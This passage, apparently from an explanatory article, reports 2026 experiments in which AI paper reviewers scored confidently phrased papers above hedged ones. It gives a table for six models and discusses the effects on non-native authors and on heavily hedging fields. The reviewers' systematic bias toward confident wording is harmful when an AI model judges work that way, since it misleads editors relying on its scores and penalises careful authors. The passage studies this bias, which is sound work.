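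In a more direct test of first language, AI reviewers showed no significant preference for native over non-native style in their overall ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rewriting for 126 papers to compare their effects. The table shows the share of papers for which each version scored higher.

| Reviewer | Native style, hedged | Non-native style, confident |
|---|---|---|
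| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 39% |
| Gemma3 | 12% | 37% |
| Qwen3 VL | 7% | 33% |
| GLM4.7 | 27% | 48% |

All six models favoured the confident paper in non-native style, so confident phrasing affected their judgements more than native style did. The preference was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

A shift toward AI reviewers might remove one disadvantage for authors who learned English later in life, since earlier studies suggest that human reviewers may mark down non-native-like English. The benefit would depend on how those authors hedge. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite research by Hyland and Milton, which found that native and non-native writers differ in the range and precision with which they express certainty. A writer with fewer ways to qualify a claim might hedge too heavily in one paper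 and too little in the next. In the rewritten papers, the native style contained 2.3 hedges per thousand words and the non-native style 1.5, but a language model produced both, so these figures don't show how real authors hedge.

Differences between fields are larger. In Hyland's counts, philosophers and marketing researchers used about twice as many hedges as physicists. The extra hedging need not hurt them when they compete with colleagues who write the same way, but it would matter where one AI reviewer scores papers from many fields together, as in a general science journal or a national research assessment.

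AI reviewers could be more likely to mark down authors who come to machine learning from other fields. By Hyland's count, biology papers contain hedges at the same rate as the rewritten papers that AI reviewers marked down. If a biologist submitted a paper to a machine learning conference and hedged as usual, it might look much like one of those rewrites to an AI reviewer. Biologists place their hedges more sensibly than the rewriting model did, so the penalty might be smaller. All the matched papers came from machine learning, so there is no direct evidence either way.

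Authors who know about the penalty have an advantage in every group. A rewrite costs only 25 cents, but scruples might deter some authors, because anyone who believes that "suggests" is the accurate word must choose between accuracy and a better score.

### Losing hedges without losing humility

Authors can state the limits of their work plainly without hedging many sentences, so even if confident wording entirely replaced hedged wording, that would not prove that intellectual humility had disappeared.

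Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers give papers credit for discussing their limitations. Baumann and colleagues searched AI reviews for phrases that recurred across papers. One of GPT-5.1's most common was "honest discussion of limitations and", which appeared in its reviews of 11.7% of the papers. The prompt had asked for this kind of credit, so the model may have used the phrase more because it was following the instruction than because it preferred such papers. A stock phrase is also easy to produce, and the credit may not have affected the rating at all.

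Neither 2026 experiment tested whether adding or removing a statement of limitations changes the score. If AI reviewers reward frank limitations but penalise hedges, authors could state firm conclusions in the abstract and put their doubts in a paragraph near the end, the habit that Hoekstra and Vazire object to. People who read only the abstract would not see those doubts.
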